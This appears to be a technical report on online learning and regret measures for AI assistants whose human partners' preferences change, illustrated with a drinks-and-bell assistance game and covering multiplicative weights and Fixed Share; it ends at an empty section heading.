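# Regret guarantees for AI assistants that cooperate with people whose preferences change

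## The repeated game and the changing preference

An AI assistant that works for one person over months or years has to act on preferences that it cannot observe directly and that may change. Researchers study a simplified version of this as a repeated game. A human and an assistant act together over many rounds and receive the same reward, which depends on a preference that only the human knows. Online learning theory, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions under an unknown future, usually evaluates such an assistant by its regret. Regret is how much less reward the assistant earned than some comparator, such as the best single way of behaving in hindsight. A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits regret for every sequence of preferences in a stated class, without assuming that future preferences will resemble current ones.

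Suppose a household assistant brings a person one drink each morning: tea, coffee or water. The person can communicate with it only by ringing a bell, either once or twice. The right drink earns both of them a reward of 1, and a wrong drink earns 0. This is the smallest case of a game that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, analyse. A morning goes as follows:

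1. The hidden preference $\theta_t$ takes its value for round $t$ (tea, say), and the person observes it.
2. The person takes an action $a_H$, here one ring or two.
3. The assistant observes $a_H$ but not $\theta_t$, and responds with an action $a_A$, here a drink.
4. Both receive the reward $r(a_H, a_A; \theta_t)$.

Ringing the bell has no effect on the reward here, so the person's action serves only as a signal. In the general game, $a_H$ can also affect the reward. A person who fills the kettle has done part of the work and has also hinted that they don't want water. The best action for earning reward may be a poor one for conveying information, and vice versa.

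A fixed way of playing consists of a code for the person (a signal for each drink, so $2^3 = 8$ possibilities) and a reading for the assistant (a drink for each signal, so $3^2 = 9$). None of the 72 pairs serves all three drinks, because there are only two signals. If the person wants tea on 5,000 of 10,000 mornings, coffee on 3,000 and water on 2,000, the best fixed pair never serves water and earns 8,000. The person and the assistant must also coordinate, because one ring for tea and two for coffee works as well as the reverse. If the person settles on one code and the assistant on the other, they earn nothing, even though they want the same thing.

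### Where the model comes from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal, such as opening a folder or cooking a dish, but cannot see the goal. The person picks a goal at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The model treats the person as part of the environment. For each goal, the person follows a fixed policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation), which does not change in response to how the assistant uses what it observes.

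Fern and colleagues did prove a regret bound for a restricted version in which the assistant makes offers that the person accepts when they are useful and otherwise ignores without penalty. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what it has seen and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them. Each rejected offer then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true goal never leaves the list, so with $|G|$ equally weighted goals there can be at most $\log_2 |G|$ rejections in an episode, or one rejection with three goals. The bound uses a demanding comparator, an oracle that knows the goal from the start, but it applies within an episode. If the person picks a new goal every time, the loss per episode need not shrink as episodes accumulate, and Fern and colleagues construct a case in which every assistant loses at least $\log_2(|G|)/2$ per episode on average.

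*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour.) Only the human observes the parameter $\theta$, which stays the same throughout the game, but both players know the prior distribution over its possible values. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about $\theta$.

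In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Acting as if alone, they make two paperclips. A robot that infers a preference for paperclips then makes 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as near-indifference and makes 50 of each, the total is 51. The person gives up 0.04 in the value of what they make themselves but gains about 3 overall. A robot that assumes people always act as if alone would misread them.

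Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, also call these games "assistance games", a name that has largely replaced the original. The 2016 paper gives a way to compute the best pair of policies by reducing the game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with partial information. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, that pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also looks for an optimal team strategy under a prior that both players know. In the drinks game, perfect coordination means knowing how often the person will want each drink and agreeing on the code in advance. A regret guarantee instead concerns players who start without the frequencies or the code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe provably optimal learning in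 assistance games as an open problem until their 2026 algorithms, although earlier algorithms had performed well empirically.

### Four reasons why a person's choices change

Suppose the person rings once every morning in January and twice every morning in March. At least four things could explain the change, and they require different responses.

A person's preference may have changed since an earlier round. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the case of Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard this and help her order fast food. They ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later preference. The repeated game scores each round by the person's preference in that round, so it favors the later one by construction.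 Under this scoring, an assistant that keeps serving the drink a person preferred in January is making mistakes if the preference has changed by March. Carroll and colleagues argue that scoring an assistant this way can go badly wrong.

A person's preference may also stay the same while they are still learning what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose average payoffs are unknown at the start. The human proposes an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human then observes the reward, while the robot observes only the proposals and pulls. A robot that pulls whichever arm the human has proposed most often does well if the human proposes the best arm most often. If the human is a greedy learner, who always proposes the arm with the best results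 so far, the pair can settle permanently on the wrong arm. For example, someone whose first coffee was stale may never ask for coffee again, and an assistant that treats this as a settled dislike will preserve the error. It would do better to bring a coffee unasked now and then, but this is a bad idea if the person really has stopped liking coffee.

A third possibility is that the person has adapted to the assistant. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a driver who behaves differently until they get used to a car's autopilot. In their model the shared reward function is fixed and the assistant knows it; only the partner's policy changes. The assistant still faces changing rewards, because the reward for an action depends on what the partner does. In the drinks game, the person may have noticed that the assistant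 brings tea after two rings and changed their code in response.

Whether a change counts as drift or adaptation depends partly on the modeller. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) represents people who adapt to a robot as having a reward that changes randomly over time, although in the underlying story their expectations of the robot's abilities change.

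Finally, the assistant may have changed the preference. Two months of coffee every morning can turn a tea drinker into a coffee drinker. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the next preference depend on the current one and on the assistant's action. The four-step round above leaves this dependence out.

The assistant cannot tell these explanations apart from the bell alone, because the record of rings is the same in all of them. Rewards help it distinguish some of them. If two rings have always meant coffee and the person now wants coffee, then coffee earns 1. If the person has switched codes and two rings now mean tea, coffee earns 0. But the assistant cannot tell from rewards whether a preference changed by itself or the assistant changed it.

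### External regret

The simplest definition compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. Let $r_t(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, with everyone else's behaviour in that round as it was, and let $a_t$ be the action that the learner took. The external regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

An "action" here can be a whole reading of the signals, such as "tea on one ring, coffee on two". Suppose that on the same 10,000 mornings the person always rings once for tea and twice for coffee or water. The best fixed reading in hindsight gets 8,000 mornings right, so an assistant that gets 7,900 right has a regret of 100. The assistant brought the wrong drink on 2,100 mornings, but its regret is only 100 because the best fixed reading would have been wrong on 2,000.

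*How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* restricts the comparator because a learner has no hope of keeping up with an arbitrary sequence of decisions chosen in hindsight. If the three drinks are equally likely each morning and the rings carry no information, an assistant can expect to be right a third of the time. A comparator free to change every morning is right every time, so every assistant has regret of about $2T/3$ against it, and this regret can't be used to judge which assistant is better.

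A learner is no-regret if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ ("sublinearly"), so that regret per round tends to zero. Total regret can still grow without limit, and a no-regret assistant is only about as good as its comparator. If a person whose rings are uninformative wants tea for 5,000 mornings and then coffee for 5,000, an assistant that always serves tea has zero external regret but serves 5,000 wrong drinks. Drift is therefore a direct problem for this definition.

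The regret formula has a further problem when the partner responds to the assistant. It swaps in a different reading but keeps the person's actual rings, although the person might well have rung differently under that reading. Radanovic and colleagues warn that regret "can become less useful" for this reason, and they need an extra condition on the game before low regret implies a good joint result. Other definitions of regret change the comparator to deal with drift or with a partner's reactions.

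### What the learner observes, and how the sequence arises

With full-information feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned, while with bandit feedback it finds out only what its own action earned. In an assistance game, the person has full information and the assistant has bandit feedback. The person knows that they wanted tea, so they can work out what any combination of signal and drink would have been worth. The assistant brought coffee, received 0, and cannot tell whether tea or water would have earned 1. The robot in the model of Chan and colleagues has even less information, since it does not receive the reward at all.

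It also matters whether earlier play can influence later preferences. In an oblivious sequence, $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_T$ are all fixed before the first round, even if the players do not know them. The preferences can still drift by any amount, however suddenly, as long as the assistant's behaviour does not affect them. In an adaptive sequence, each preference may depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Proofs usually describe the adaptive case using an adversary who picks the worst preference each time, but an ordinary person who gets tired of tea after a week of it also produces an adaptive sequence.

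The guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues hold for oblivious sequences. For adaptive sequences, they prove that with three drinks and two signals, any pair of learners has worst-case regret of at least $T/6$ against the best fixed code and reading, or about 1,667 drinks in 10,000 mornings. Single learners face a similar obstacle. According to *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014), an unrestricted adaptive adversary can force policy regret, which counts the adversary's reactions, to grow in proportion to $T$. Policy regret is the subject of *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012).

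### How to read a bound

Regret theorems usually give a rate such as $\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 100$ this is 10, or 0.1 per round, and at $T = 10{,}000$ it is 100, or 0.01 per round. A rate of $T^{3/4}$ is also sublinear, but at $T = 10{,}000$ it is 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

A simple example shows why $\sqrt{T}$ appears so often. Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.505 and coffee otherwise, and gives no signal. Over 10,000 mornings they will want tea about 5,050 times, with a standard deviation of 50, so even the full record is not enough to tell reliably which drink they prefer. Always serving the wrong drink adds 0.01 of regret a morning, for a total of 100, which is $\sqrt{T}$. If the preference were stronger, each mistake would add more regret but the preference would be detectable sooner. If it were weaker, mistakes would hardly matter. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an argument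 of this form to prove that no pair of algorithms can beat the $\sqrt{T}$ rate on every assistance game.

Rates also depend on the number of actions $K$. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives the best achievable worst-case regret, up to constant factors, as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ with full information and $\sqrt{KT}$ with bandit feedback. For the nine readings in the drinks game and $T = 10{,}000$ mornings, or about 27 years, these are about 148 and 300. With 20 drinks and 5 signals there are $20^5$ readings, or 3.2 million. The full-information figure rises only to about 387, but the bandit figure rises to about 179,000, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 10,000. (An assistant facing a fixed code can learn the right drink for each signal separately, which reduces the bandit figure to about 1,000.) A sublinear bound may therefore be worthless at any realistic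 $T$, so it's worth calculating its value before relying on it.

According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a learner with $K$ actions and full information needs on the order of $(\ln K)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring regret per round down to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the constant, a learner with three actions needs about 110 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 11,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

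### Proofs, simulations and experiments

A proof of a guarantee covers every preference sequence in its class, including ones that nobody would think to test. The proof does not show that an actual person's preferences fall into that class. If people tire of a drink because the assistant keeps bringing it, a theorem for oblivious sequences does not apply to them.

The $T/6$ result for adaptive preferences rules out any guarantee of sublinear regret under those conditions, so obtaining one requires a smaller class of sequences or a weaker comparator. The result doesn't show that a typical household would lose close to a sixth of its drinks, because the proof constructs preferences that respond to the players in the most damaging way available.

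Simulations show some of what happens between the worst case and the typical one. The researcher writes the simulated person and so knows every $\theta_t$, which makes regret easy to compute. But the result depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one. Chan and colleagues examine this by training a robot with one model of human learning and testing it with another. This measures the damage from a wrong model, though both models are still the researchers' own.

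Experiments with people remove that dependence. Fern and colleagues found that their assistants substantially reduced the work that human subjects had to do in two game-like environments. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a table-clearing experiment in which teams performed better with the paper's approach than with policies that assume the person will adapt completely to the robot. These results compare one assistant with another, or with no assistance. Regret is harder to measure because it depends on the reward of actions the assistant did not take, which is usually unknown when nobody else can see the person's preference. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling participants what to want, but then the preference changes only when the experimenter changes it.

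## What regret is measured against

Suppose an assistant chooses between two options, A and B, for 100 rounds. A is right in rounds 1 to 50 and B is right in rounds 51 to 100. The right option earns 1 and the other earns 0. An assistant that always plays A earns 50. The best single option in hindsight also earns 50, so the assistant's external regret is 0. But a comparator that plays the right option in every round earns 100, so the assistant's regret against that comparator is 50.

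Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) use this example in *ANACONDA*, extended to $T$ rounds, to argue that regret against a fixed option becomes meaningless when preferences change. They study dueling bandits, where a learner offers two options at a time and sees only which one the person prefers. An assistant that plays A until round 60 and then B earns 90, so its external regret is −40 and its regret against the changing comparator is 10. External regret ranks this second assistant above the first, but both satisfy a guarantee of low external regret.

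### Comparators that change over time

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action of each round:

$$R_T^{\text{dyn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Dynamic regret depends on whether $r_t(a)$ is the actual or expected reward. Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.7 every morning and coffee otherwise, and the assistant always serves tea. With actual rewards, the comparator switches to coffee whenever the person wants it, which is about 30 mornings in 100, so the assistant's dynamic regret over 100 mornings is about 30. With expected rewards, tea is best every morning and the regret is 0. Kleine Buening and Saha define regret with probabilities, so their comparator changes only when the person's tendencies change. In the drinks game, the hidden preference is the drink the person wants that morning, and the person can signal it, so actual rewards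 are the natural choice.

Tracking regret limits the comparator to $p$ segments, with one action in each:

$$R_T^{\text{track}}(p) = \max_{b \in \mathcal{B}_p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r_t(b_t) - r_t(a_t) \big).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_p$ is the set of action sequences $b = (b_1, \dots, b_T)$ that change at most $p - 1$ times. Tracking regret equals external regret when $p = 1$ and dynamic regret when $p = T$. In the A-then-B example, the comparator can be right every time with $p = 2$, so the assistant that always plays A has a tracking regret of 50.

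Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, instead look at every stretch of consecutive rounds and take the one on which the learner did worst:

$$R_T^{\text{int}} = \max_{1 \le q \le s \le T} \left( \max_a \sum_{t=q}^{s} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=q}^{s} r_t(a_t) \right).$$

Low external regret doesn't ensure low interval regret, because each stretch has its own best action. In one example, a learner sets a dial between −1 and 1 and loses the squared distance from the right setting, which is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. The learner uses a standard method called follow-the-leader, which plays the setting that would have been best so far. Here that is the average of the past right settings. Over 100 rounds, starting from 0, the learner loses about 102.5. The best fixed setting, 0, loses 100, so the learner's external regret is only about 2.5.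 But in the second half, its dial moves gradually from 1 towards 0 when it should be at −1. It loses about 101.5 over those 50 rounds, while a fixed setting of −1 would have lost nothing.

A learner with interval regret $R$ has tracking regret at most $pR$, because its regret is at most $R$ on each of the comparator's $p$ segments. As Hazan and Seshadhri note, the converse can fail because regret can be negative. An assistant that is right for the first 75 rounds of A-then-B and wrong for the last 25 has an external regret of −25 but an interval regret of 25.

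Dynamic, tracking and interval regret change the action in each round and hold everything else fixed, including the person's behaviour and the whole sequence of preferences, so they ignore how the person would have reacted to a different assistant. This makes sense for drift that would have happened anyway. It also makes sense for a person who is still learning a fixed preference, as long as the actions are drinks, because the true value of coffee does not depend on what the person believes about it. It makes less sense if the actions are ways of reading the person's requests, since someone who had tasted other drinks might have made other requests.

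### How much the preference drifts

Because no learner can keep up with arbitrary changes, guarantees for dynamic regret depend on some measure of how much drift there was. The common measures are the number of switches $S$, the variation budget $V_T$ and the path length $P_T$:

$$S = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{a_t^* \neq a_{t-1}^*\}, \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_a |r_t(a) - r_{t-1}(a)|, \qquad P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert.$$

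Here $a_t^*$ is the best action in round $t$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $u_t$ is the comparator's choice in round $t$, written as a vector.

Take six mornings on which a person wants tea with the following probabilities, and coffee otherwise. Expected rewards equal these probabilities.

| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
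| Probability of tea | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Better drink | tea | tea | tea | coffee | coffee | tea |
| Change in probability | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The better drink changes on mornings 4 and 6, so $S = 2$. The changes in probability add up to $V_T = 0.9$. The path length is measured for a comparator that serves the better drink each morning. If tea is $(1, 0)$ and coffee is $(0, 1)$, the Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, so the two switches give $P_T = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

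The value of $P_T$ depends on the choice of distance. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest change in any one coordinate, which would give 2 here. Some authors apply the term "path length" to the preference parameter rather than to the comparator. If the parameter is the probability of tea, the path length over these six mornings is 0.9, the same as $V_T$.

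$S$ and $V_T$ can differ greatly on the same sequence. Suppose the probability of tea alternates between 0.51 and 0.49 for 10,000 mornings. The better drink switches 9,999 times, so $S$ is 9,999, but $V_T$ is only about 200. An assistant that always serves tea has a dynamic regret of 100. If the probability instead alternates between 0.95 and 0.65, $V_T$ is about 3,000 but $S$ is 0, and always serving tea has no dynamic regret.

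Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options. The first beats each of the others with probability 0.55 in every round. The second always beats the third in odd rounds and always loses to it in even rounds. The best option never changes, but the count of all preference changes and the total variation both go up every round, so they prefer to count only changes of the best option. They also define a stricter count, which ignores changes that are slight or soon reversed. Under this count, a change is included only after every option has fallen clearly behind the best one over some stretch of rounds. With $K$ options, an option is clearly behind if its total loss over a stretch of $n$ rounds is at least $\sqrt{Kn}$. For two options over 100 rounds, that is about 14.

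In the A-then-B example, $S = 1$ and $V_T = 1$. With $S + 1$ segments, the tracking comparator can switch whenever the best action changes, so tracking regret equals dynamic regret.

### Comparators that include the person's reactions

Suppose a person wants tea every morning, but drinking coffee makes them sleep so badly that no drink pleases them the next day. An assistant serves coffee for 100 mornings and earns nothing. Tea would have earned 1 on the first morning, but every drink would have earned 0 on the other 99 because of the previous day's coffee. The assistant's external regret is therefore 1, although always serving tea would have earned 100.

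Policy regret corrects this by letting the reward depend on the whole history of the learner's actions, $r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$, and replacing that whole history:

$$R_T^{\text{pol}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \ldots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t).$$

External regret would replace only the current action, so the first sum would use $r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, a)$. The coffee-serving assistant's policy regret is 100. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* describes an algorithm that, like this assistant, keeps repeating an action that makes every option worse in the next round as "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

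Policy regret applies both when a person changes their behaviour and when the assistant changes the person's preference, because the formula does not distinguish the two. In the second case, a comparator strategy can score well because it would have given the person a preference that is easy to satisfy. This is one objection to judging an assistant by the person's current preference.

Policy regret is usually measured against a single action repeated throughout. If the preference sequence is oblivious, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the assistant does, policy regret equals external regret, and the assistant that always plays A in the A-then-B example has zero policy regret. Liu and colleagues propose repeated policy regret, which accounts for the person's reactions to the assistant and also lets the comparator's strategy change slowly.

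Stackelberg regret idealises the partner's reaction. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks a best response to it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, compare the leader's total reward with what the best commitment would have earned:

$$R_T^{\text{Stack}} = T \cdot V - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t), \qquad V = \max_x u(x, y^*(x)).$$

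Here $u$ is the leader's reward, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the strategies that the leader and follower play in round $t$, and $y^*(x)$ is a best response to $x$, with ties broken in the leader's favor. The follower in this model is a no-regret learner, who takes time to approach a best response. The policy-regret comparator would include the reward lost during that time, while the Stackelberg comparator assumes a best response from the first round.

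In an assistance game, the assistant can lead by committing to an interpretation of the person's signals. In the three-drink household described earlier, which wants tea on half of all mornings, the best commitment is "tea on one ring, coffee on two". If the person rings accordingly, they get the right drink on 80% of mornings, so $V = 0.8$. Two papers use versions of this comparator with a similar division of roles. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a cooperative game whose follower knows the true reward and always responds optimally. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies followers who each have a type that takes a new value every round, much like a hidden preference, and who respond to the leader's current strategy without considering future rounds.

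Two players can both have zero external regret and still do badly against the Stackelberg comparator. Suppose the assistant serves tea whatever it hears, and the person, who has noticed this, always rings once. Over 10,000 mornings they earn 5,000, while the best commitment would have earned 8,000. The assistant cannot improve by interpreting the rings differently, because they carry no information, and the person cannot improve by changing their code, because the assistant ignores it.

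Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, found that when people try to game a classifier, sublinear external regret can, in the worst case, occur with linear Stackelberg regret, and sublinear Stackelberg regret with linear external regret. The second case depends on the players having opposed interests. When two players share a fixed reward, $V$ is the highest reward that any pair of actions can earn, so a leader with sublinear regret against $V$ also has sublinear external regret.

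### A fixed policy for a changing preference

The comparator in assistance regret is the best fixed pair of policies, one for each player:

$$R_T^{\text{assist}} = \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H(\theta_t), \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta_t)); \theta_t\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_{H,t}, a_{A,t}; \theta_t).$$

Although its comparator is fixed, assistance regret does not have the same problem with drift as external regret. The comparator's code and reading stay the same for all $T$ rounds, but the actions they produce can change every round because the human's policy $\pi_H$ takes the current preference $\theta_t$ as its input.

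If the person in the A-then-B example has a bell, a pair in which the person rings once for A and twice for B, and the assistant plays accordingly, is right in all 100 rounds. A pair whose assistant always plays A therefore has an assistance regret of 50. If the preference alternates between A and B every round, the same comparator still earns 100. The comparator for dynamic regret also earns 100 here, but it has to switch 99 times. Kleine Buening and Saha prove a bound on dynamic regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$ for $S$ switches over $T$ rounds, which is about 99 for this sequence, ignoring constants and logarithms. The definition of the assistance comparator does not involve the number of switches.

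How much the person can communicate limits the assistance comparator. With three drinks and two signals, the best fixed pair earns 8,000 in 10,000 mornings, while the dynamic comparator earns 10,000. If the person could ring only once, the bell would convey nothing and the comparator would be the best single drink. It would then earn 50 on A-then-B, and the assistant that always plays A would again have a regret of 0.

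Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that assistance regret is the external regret of an imaginary planner who chooses both policies before seeing each preference. They also show that the planner only needs to search over readings, because the best code for a given reading is the person's best response to it. The comparator therefore earns what a leading assistant could have earned by committing to the best reading in hindsight. The assistant's own external regret, measured over readings, can never exceed the pair's assistance regret, because a fixed reading cannot earn more with the rings the person actually made than with the best ring each morning. Assistance regret can, however, exceed the assistant's external regret, as it does for the pair that served only tea, whose assistance regret is 3,000.

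Because assistance regret measures the performance of the pair, it can be large even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. If a person rings once every morning regardless of what they want, no assistant can earn more than 5,000, but the comparator also replaces the person's code and earns 8,000. A person who is still learning what they like cannot follow a code that takes their true preference as input, so their ignorance adds to the regret. When a person changes their code in response to the assistant, the regret evaluates both of them as learners. The comparator does not replace the person's preferences, however. If months of coffee have turned a tea drinker into a coffee drinker, the comparator is scored on the coffee preference too.

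A guarantee can also weaken the comparator by multiplying its total by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. The efficient algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have guarantees with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. In the three-drink example, this lowers the comparator from 8,000 to about 5,057, barely more than the 5,000 a pair earns by ignoring the bell and always having tea. For this household, meeting the guarantee would not show that the pair had learned to communicate.

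### Two meanings of "adaptive regret"

Hazan and Seshadhri call their measure "adaptive regret", and the term has the same meaning in much of online learning theory. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use it for a form of policy regret. In their setting, two players, Alice and Bob, repeat a game forever. Alice's adaptive regret is the long-run average reward she would have earned by following the best strategy in some set from the start, minus the long-run average reward she actually earned. Both averages include the effects of Bob's reactions. Liu and colleagues mention the two conflicting uses of the term in a footnote.

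This report calls the two meanings of adaptive regret "interval regret", which holds the partner's actual moves fixed, and "policy regret", which is Loftin and Oliehoek's sense. The two can differ widely, as in one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples. Bob cooperates as long as Alice plays her first action, and each round then pays 2. If she ever plays her second action, he switches permanently to a safe action that pays 1 whatever she does. Suppose Alice plays the second action once, earning 0, and the first action ever after. With Bob's moves held fixed, she could have gained only 2 more, all of it in the first round, so her interval regret is 2 however long the game lasts. Her policy regret is 1 per round forever. The assistant that always plays A, by contrast, has an interval regret of 50 and a policy regret of 0.

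### The comparators side by side

The last column refers to the four reasons a person's choices change: their preference drifts, they are still learning it, they adapt to the assistant, or the assistant changes their preference.

| Regret | Comparator | What stays as it was | Causes of change it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Best single action | The person's behaviour and all preferences | A person still learning a fixed preference, if actions are drinks |
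| Tracking | Best sequence with $p$ segments | Same as external | Same as external, plus drift with few switches |
| Dynamic | Best action of each round | Same as external | Same as external, plus drift if $S$, $V_T$ or $P_T$ is small |
| Interval | Best single action on each stretch of rounds | Same as external | Same as external, plus drift with long stable stretches |
| Policy | Best single action, repeated from the start | The person's way of reacting | Learning, adaptation and changes caused by the assistant, but not drift |
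| Stackelberg | Best commitment by the leader | The rewards, and how often each preference occurs | Adaptation by best response, and drift if the frequencies are stable |
| Assistance | Best fixed code and reading | All preferences | Any amount of drift that the assistant does not influence; adaptation counts as part of the pair's play |

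## Proofs for a learner that sees its rewards

Tracking regret and dynamic regret compare the learner with a target that changes over time. Several algorithms achieve sublinear regret against such a target if it doesn't change too much and the learner sees a numerical reward after every round. The proofs are for a single learner, and later results about assistants adapt them.

The running example is an assistant that serves one of four drinks (tea, coffee, water or juice) on each of 10,000 mornings. There is no bell. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

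### Multiplicative weights

Suppose the assistant has full-information feedback, so it finds out each day what every drink would have earned. Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights, keeps a probability $p_t(a)$ for each of the $K$ actions, starting at $1/K$. After each round it increases the probability of actions that would have done well:

$$v_{t+1}(a) = \frac{p_t(a)\, e^{\eta r_t(a)}}{\sum_{i} p_t(i)\, e^{\eta r_t(i)}}.$$

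It then draws the next action using $p_{t+1} = v_{t+1}$. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly one round affects the probabilities.

The proof compares the learner's expected reward in a round, $\bar r_t = \sum_a p_t(a) r_t(a)$, with the reward of any action $b$. Taking logarithms of the update and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the denominator gives

$$r_t(b) - \bar r_t \le \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{v_{t+1}(b)}{p_t(b)} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

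Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove this inequality for losses instead of rewards in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*. The inequality means that the learner can fall far behind $b$ in a round only if the probability of $b$ rises. That probability starts at $1/K$ and cannot exceed 1, so the logarithms add up to at most $\ln K$ over all rounds. External regret is therefore at most $\ln K/\eta + \eta T/8$. This bound is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$, or about 83 for the four drinks.

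Now suppose the person wants tea for 5,000 mornings and coffee for the next 5,000. With $\eta \approx 0.033$, the assistant serves about 42 wrong drinks in the first half. By the end of that half, the probability of tea is about $10^{72}$ times that of coffee. Each further morning reduces this ratio by only about 3%, so coffee needs another 5,000 mornings to catch up. The assistant serves the wrong drink on about 4,979 of the last 5,000 mornings, yet its external regret is only about 21.

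Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, find the same problem in a simulated market. Two sellers choose between a price of 1 and a price of 2 using Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for bandit feedback. The higher price is better for the first half of the season. Customers then become more sensitive to price, and the lower price is better. On average over 750 simulations, the sellers' play converges to the higher price in the first half but does not converge to the lower price in the second.

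### Fixed Share

Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, adds one step. After each multiplicative update, the algorithm takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every action's probability and divides the total equally among all the actions:

$$p_{t+1}(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, v_{t+1}(a) + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

After any update, each action has a probability of at least $\alpha/K$, however badly it has done. If $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm is ordinary multiplicative weights.

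The same inequality proves the tracking bound. Let $b_t$ be the comparator's action in round $t$, and add up the inequality along the sequence $b_1, \dots, b_T$. While the comparator keeps the same action, successive logarithms cancel, except for a cost of $\ln \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ per round for the probability that the algorithm redistributes. When the comparator switches, its new action already has a probability of at least $\alpha/K$, so the switch costs at most $\ln(K/\alpha)$. For a comparator with $p$ segments,

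$$R_T^{\text{track}}(p) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln K + (p-1) \ln \frac{K}{\alpha} + (T-p) \ln \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$ and $\alpha$, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{Tp}{2}\left(\ln K + \ln\frac{eT}{p}\right)},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{Tp}$ up to logarithms. For the four drinks this is about 330 with two segments and 682 with ten.

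In the tea-then-coffee example, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.1$ are close to the best values for one switch. With these values, coffee overtakes tea about 80 mornings after the switch instead of 5,000, and the assistant serves roughly 100 wrong drinks in total. Choosing them requires a reasonable guess at $p$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the assistant recover faster from a switch but serve more wrong drinks when nothing has changed.

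Fixed Share also has low interval regret. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are tuned for stretches of up to $n$ rounds, its regret on any such stretch is at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(eKn)}$, or about 68 for $n = 1{,}000$ and four drinks.

### Gradual drift and path length

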